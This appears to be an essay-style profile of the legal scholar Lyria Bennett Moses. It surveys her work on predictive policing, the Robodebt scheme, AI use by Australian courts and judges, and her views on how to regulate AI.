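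In *Algorithmic prediction in policing*, Bennett Moses and Chan (2018) reviewed the theories and techniques behind predictive policing software, but did not test a program themselves. They identified what police have to assume when they rely on the software, including that the data are accurate. Police records only include crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed, so a suburb with more patrols will tend to have more recorded crime. Police using the software may then send even more patrols there.

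Police also have to assume that future crime will follow past patterns, and that whatever the program leaves out doesn't matter. A new train station could make both assumptions wrong. A program that maps crime also treats location as the most important fact about it, which affects the response as well as the forecast. The obvious response to a map of risky streets is to patrol them, even if better locks or a youth program would prevent more burglaries.

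Bennett Moses and Chan found that independent studies had not confirmed the media's success stories about crime-forecasting software. If burglaries fall after a force buys the software, they may have been falling anyway, or the extra patrols may have worked without any forecast. A fair test needs similar areas where police patrol just as much but don't use the software. Bennett Moses and Chan also worried about programs whose makers keep the method secret. An officer who can't find out why the software chose a street can't explain the choice to residents or a court.

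Some American police forces have since given up the kind of software they reviewed. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts that the Los Angeles police stopped using a program called PredPol in spring 2020, after years of criticism that included concerns about racial bias. That June, Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. In Australia, Birks, Townsley and Hart (2023) were still assessing whether the method was viable and useful in *Predictive policing in an Australian context*. Newer software may well forecast better, but if it learns from the same records, its forecasts will still partly reflect where police have been looking.

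In a 2017 article, Bennett Moses and Chan also examined how staff in Australian security agencies made sense of Big Data. They argued that the staff's existing habits and outlook influence what a new technology changes. UNSW lists later work by Bennett Moses with Chan and others on information sharing between agencies, how analysts produce intelligence, and public attitudes to government surveillance of social media.

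### Automated government and Robodebt

Bennett Moses wrote *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making* (2019) with Monika Zalnieriute and the constitutional lawyer George Williams. The paper focuses on three parts of the rule of law: transparency and accountability, predictability and consistency, and equality before the law. Its four case studies are debt collection from Australian welfare recipients, risk scores for American judges, social credit in China and automated welfare in Sweden.

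In the Australian case, the Robodebt scheme, the government looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only an annual total, so the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their $26,000 in earnings averages $1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. The software would treat them as having earned $1,000 a fortnight while they were unemployed, and the government could demand money they didn't owe.

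Robodebt does badly on transparency and accountability. Many people could not tell how their debt had arisen, and they had to find old payslips to disprove it. It looks better on consistency, since the software used the same calculation for everyone, but that calculation did not match the legislation. Someone who had read the law and reported their income honestly could not have predicted the debt. On equality, the errors mostly affected people with irregular work, who are often poor.

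In November 2019, some months after the article came out, the government conceded that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. Robodebt also illustrates Bennett Moses's wider argument against making technology the target of regulation. The fault was in simple arithmetic, so a law covering only machine learning would not have applied to it.

### A guide for judges

*AI Decision-Making and the Courts* (2022) is a guide for judges, tribunal members and court administrators. Felicity Bell, Bennett Moses, Michael Legg, Jacob Silove and Zalnieriute wrote it for the Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration, which does research and training for courts. They revised it in December 2023, and the institute turned it into a website in 2024. The latest version (Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues, 2026) mainly updates the chapters on AI terms and on how courts use AI. Vicki McNamara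 is now an author, and Silove and Zalnieriute are no longer listed.

According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, a chapter of its report on AI in the courts, this was the first guide to consider the subject in detail for Australia. It has no list of approved tools. It explains the technology, describes how courts use it, and considers the effect on judicial values such as open justice, procedural fairness and access to justice. It then gives courts questions to answer before they adopt anything:

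- What problem would the tool solve, and does the law authorise its use?
- Are the stakes high, or the people involved vulnerable?
- How will the court test the tool, and has it consulted the people affected?
- Will the public accept it, and will they still have confidence in judges?

Bennett Moses (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, explained that questions about using AI depend too much on context to be answered by a fixed set of rules. She separated three issues: whether the available tools do a job well now, whether AI could do it in principle, and whether anyone should use AI for it. She wrote that people get excited about what AI could do and worry about whether it should be used, but most problems in practice come from a badly defined purpose and poor implementation. Legal projects are especially prone to these problems because the lawyers who commission them often know little about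 AI.

### Mistakes that better models may fix

In 2023 Bennett Moses published a comment on an article by Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, about robot judges. She asked how far concerns about AI judges come from limits that technology may overcome and how far from something more fundamental, a distinction that is also useful for sorting her own objections.

Her fullest treatment of AI in courts is *Stochastic Judges*, a 2024 article about using large language models to draft all or part of a judgment. Its abstract, in Thomson Reuters' *Australian Law Journal update vol 98 pt 9* (2024), lists three issues: the quality of the output, the wider outcomes, and whether changing how judges write judgments would be appropriate.

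The objections about quality are the most likely to become outdated. Early chatbots often made up cases. A submission from UNSW Law & Justice and the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession (January 2025) gave several Australian examples, including one in Victoria's Court of Appeal, where a litigant without a lawyer seems to have used ChatGPT to write submissions citing nonexistent cases.

Models could also reach wildly different conclusions about legal texts when the format of a question changed, as *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found. Allens benchmarked models on Australian law in 2025 and found that they still fell short of the critical analysis that reliable advice requires. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are a poor guide to the models a court could buy at the end of 2026.

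Checking can remain a problem even when mistakes become rare. Annabelle Bennett, a retired Federal Court judge, gave an example at a 2025 forum where she and Bennett Moses both spoke (Croucher, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Panel Session 1*). She had asked ChatGPT about a former chief justice, and it got the university where he had been chancellor wrong. She noticed only because she already knew the answer. The UNSW submission also warned that people may stop checking a system that is usually right, and that checking everything may not save them much time.

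Bennett Moses also objects that AI could tie the law to the past. In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), she used the example of *Mabo*, the case in which the High Court first recognised native title. A system that followed precedent might have produced a decision that was correct under existing law, whereas the judges rethought that law. Her objection is partly about ability, and a later model may be able to argue for a bold change in the law. But someone would still have to decide whether the model had the authority to make that change.

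### Objections that don't depend on accuracy

Bennett Moses's main argument is that judges exercise judgment, which is different from predicting a result or imitating the text of a decision. She compares judging to an election. Even if opinion polls almost always matched the vote, we would not replace elections with polls, because it matters that voters make the choice.

The analogy with voting is good but imperfect. We want voters to choose partly because the choice belongs to them, and there is no correct answer that a poll could identify. A judge is supposed to apply existing law, and most people would say an easy case has a correct answer. The argument therefore seems stronger for hard cases and sentencing than for an undisputed parking fine.

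She also imagined a perfect electronic copy of a human judge. It could presumably exercise judgment, but she still had three concerns. People might not accept the copy as a legitimate decision-maker. Its morals might not keep up with society's, just as an eighteenth-century judge could learn modern legal doctrine without learning to respect women as equals. And it would not be subject to the law in the way people are. Human judges know that they could be sued or prosecuted under the rules they apply, which gives them a reason not to apply those rules arbitrarily, but prison or damages would not mean the same thing to a machine.

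This last concern is her most original, and greater accuracy would not resolve it. But human judges don't always share the risks of the people before them either. An Australian citizen who decides deportation cases will never face deportation under the same rules, and few judges will ever depend on unemployment benefits. Bennett Moses could reply that judges are still subject to the law as a whole. That is true, but being subject to the law restrains them less in the areas where the people affected have least power.

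Two of her other concerns are that judges who let software write their drafts may lose the skill of judging, and that the public may lose confidence in the courts. Both could happen even if the software made no mistakes. But these concerns depend on how people behave, so they could turn out to be wrong. If people came to trust AI decisions more than human ones, for example, public confidence would become an argument for AI.

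### The case for using AI in court

The Canadian scholar Benjamin Alarie has argued that replacing judges with a system would be reasonable if outside observers rate its judgments as equally good. Bennett Moses acknowledges that judges who want to be assessed only on their legal reasoning are vulnerable to this argument. Stephen Gageler, Chief Justice of the High Court, said in 2025 that a model given the law reports could probably produce something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment. He expected its predictive power to approach or surpass an individual judge's within two years. He planned to trial AI for editing judgments, but not for writing them.

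Others argue for AI on practical grounds, citing delay. Bennett told the forum that judges are under heavy pressure to decide faster, and that AI could find useful dissenting judgments among far more decisions than anyone could read. But she thought letting AI make the decision would be an unconstitutional delegation of judicial power. In a British study that the Victorian Law Reform Commission cites, 12 judges saw possible uses in summarising, proofreading, small claims and first drafts in busy courts.

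The Supreme Court of Victoria saw no need for judges to disclose AI that merely supports their work. It told the commission that its reasons for decision stand on their own and that an appeal can correct any error in them. This is a serious answer to worries about quality, but many people who lose can't afford to appeal.

The best argument for using AI more in court decisions is probably delay. Someone owed a few hundred dollars may prefer a machine's decision next week to a judge's next year, especially if they can still ask for a judge afterwards. Bennett Moses's objections don't clearly rule this out if both sides agree to it.

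### What Victoria did with the advice

Three of the people who wrote the court guide also helped write the January 2025 submission to the commission's inquiry. The submission advised against requiring everyone to disclose all use of AI, because Microsoft Word and ordinary legal software now contain AI features that users may not know about. It recommended that disclosure depend on the risk, but that courts always disclose their own use, even for filing, and that judges have to disclose theirs if lawyers do.

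They also doubted that New South Wales needed to ban the use of generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements. Perjury is already a crime, and lawyers already have duties to the court. They advised that courts should generally avoid systems that can't provide some form of explanation, that people should have a quick way to reach a human, and that courts across Australia should agree on one set of rules.

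The Victorian Law Reform Commission's report reached parliament on 3 February 2026 with 30 recommendations. The inquiry was the first by an Australian law reform body into courts' use of AI, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Victorian Law Reform Commission suggests banning AI use in judicial decision-making*. The commission recommended guidelines that prohibit judges from using AI to make decisions but allow them to use it for support. The report cites Bennett Moses on public confidence, the difference between judgment and prediction, and why models should not write whole judgments.

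Her work clearly helped the commission explain its position, but it is harder to say that she changed the result, since everyone who gave the commission a view on the prohibition supported it. The commission disagreed with the UNSW group about disclosure. It didn't want individual judges to disclose supportive uses, and preferred a public list of the AI tools that courts provide.

### Advice on regulating AI

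Bennett Moses wrote a textbook with Michael Guihot, *Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Law* (2021), which has since had a second edition. She has also served on Standards Australia's AI committee, which contributes to international standards. Her 2024 article on judging uses the definition of AI from one of these standards because it separates AI from autonomy. The definition therefore also covers systems in which people and software work together, which she expects to be the most useful kind in courts.

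At the 2025 forum she said more about discrimination, which she often uses as her example. Computer scientists have produced more than 30 precise definitions of fairness, she said, but no system can satisfy them all. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants meet an employer's standard. Software that selects exactly those people treats every qualified applicant alike, but it selects more men. If it has to select 50 of each, it must reject ten qualified men and accept ten women who don't meet the standard. Discrimination law does not specify which kind of fairness the employer should choose. It may even encourage the employer to delete applicants' sex from the data, which can make the unfairness worse.

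She wants lawmakers to decide which outcomes matter and what tests companies should run. She admitted that it is hard to win political support for this. Politicians get credit for promising to regulate AI, which people fear, whereas clarifying several discrimination statutes takes more work and brings less reward.

Bennett Moses tests an AI-specific rule by asking whether it would be any worse without the reference to AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans AI systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. She pointed out that if the ban didn't mention AI, it would also cover the same manipulation by other means, and she saw nothing wrong with that.

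She made a submission in 2024 to the Senate committee on adopting AI. The committee later recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses, which is not the approach she prefers. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 was closer to her view, since it relied mainly on existing laws and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails, though this does not show that she influenced it. The plan also matches only part of her advice, because she wants Parliament to repair existing laws where they fail.

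Proposals for safety mandates in November 2026 reopened the question. Some such rules could pass her test. A duty to check a powerful model for dangerous abilities before release makes little sense unless it mentions the model, just as New South Wales could not require frame hives without mentioning hives.
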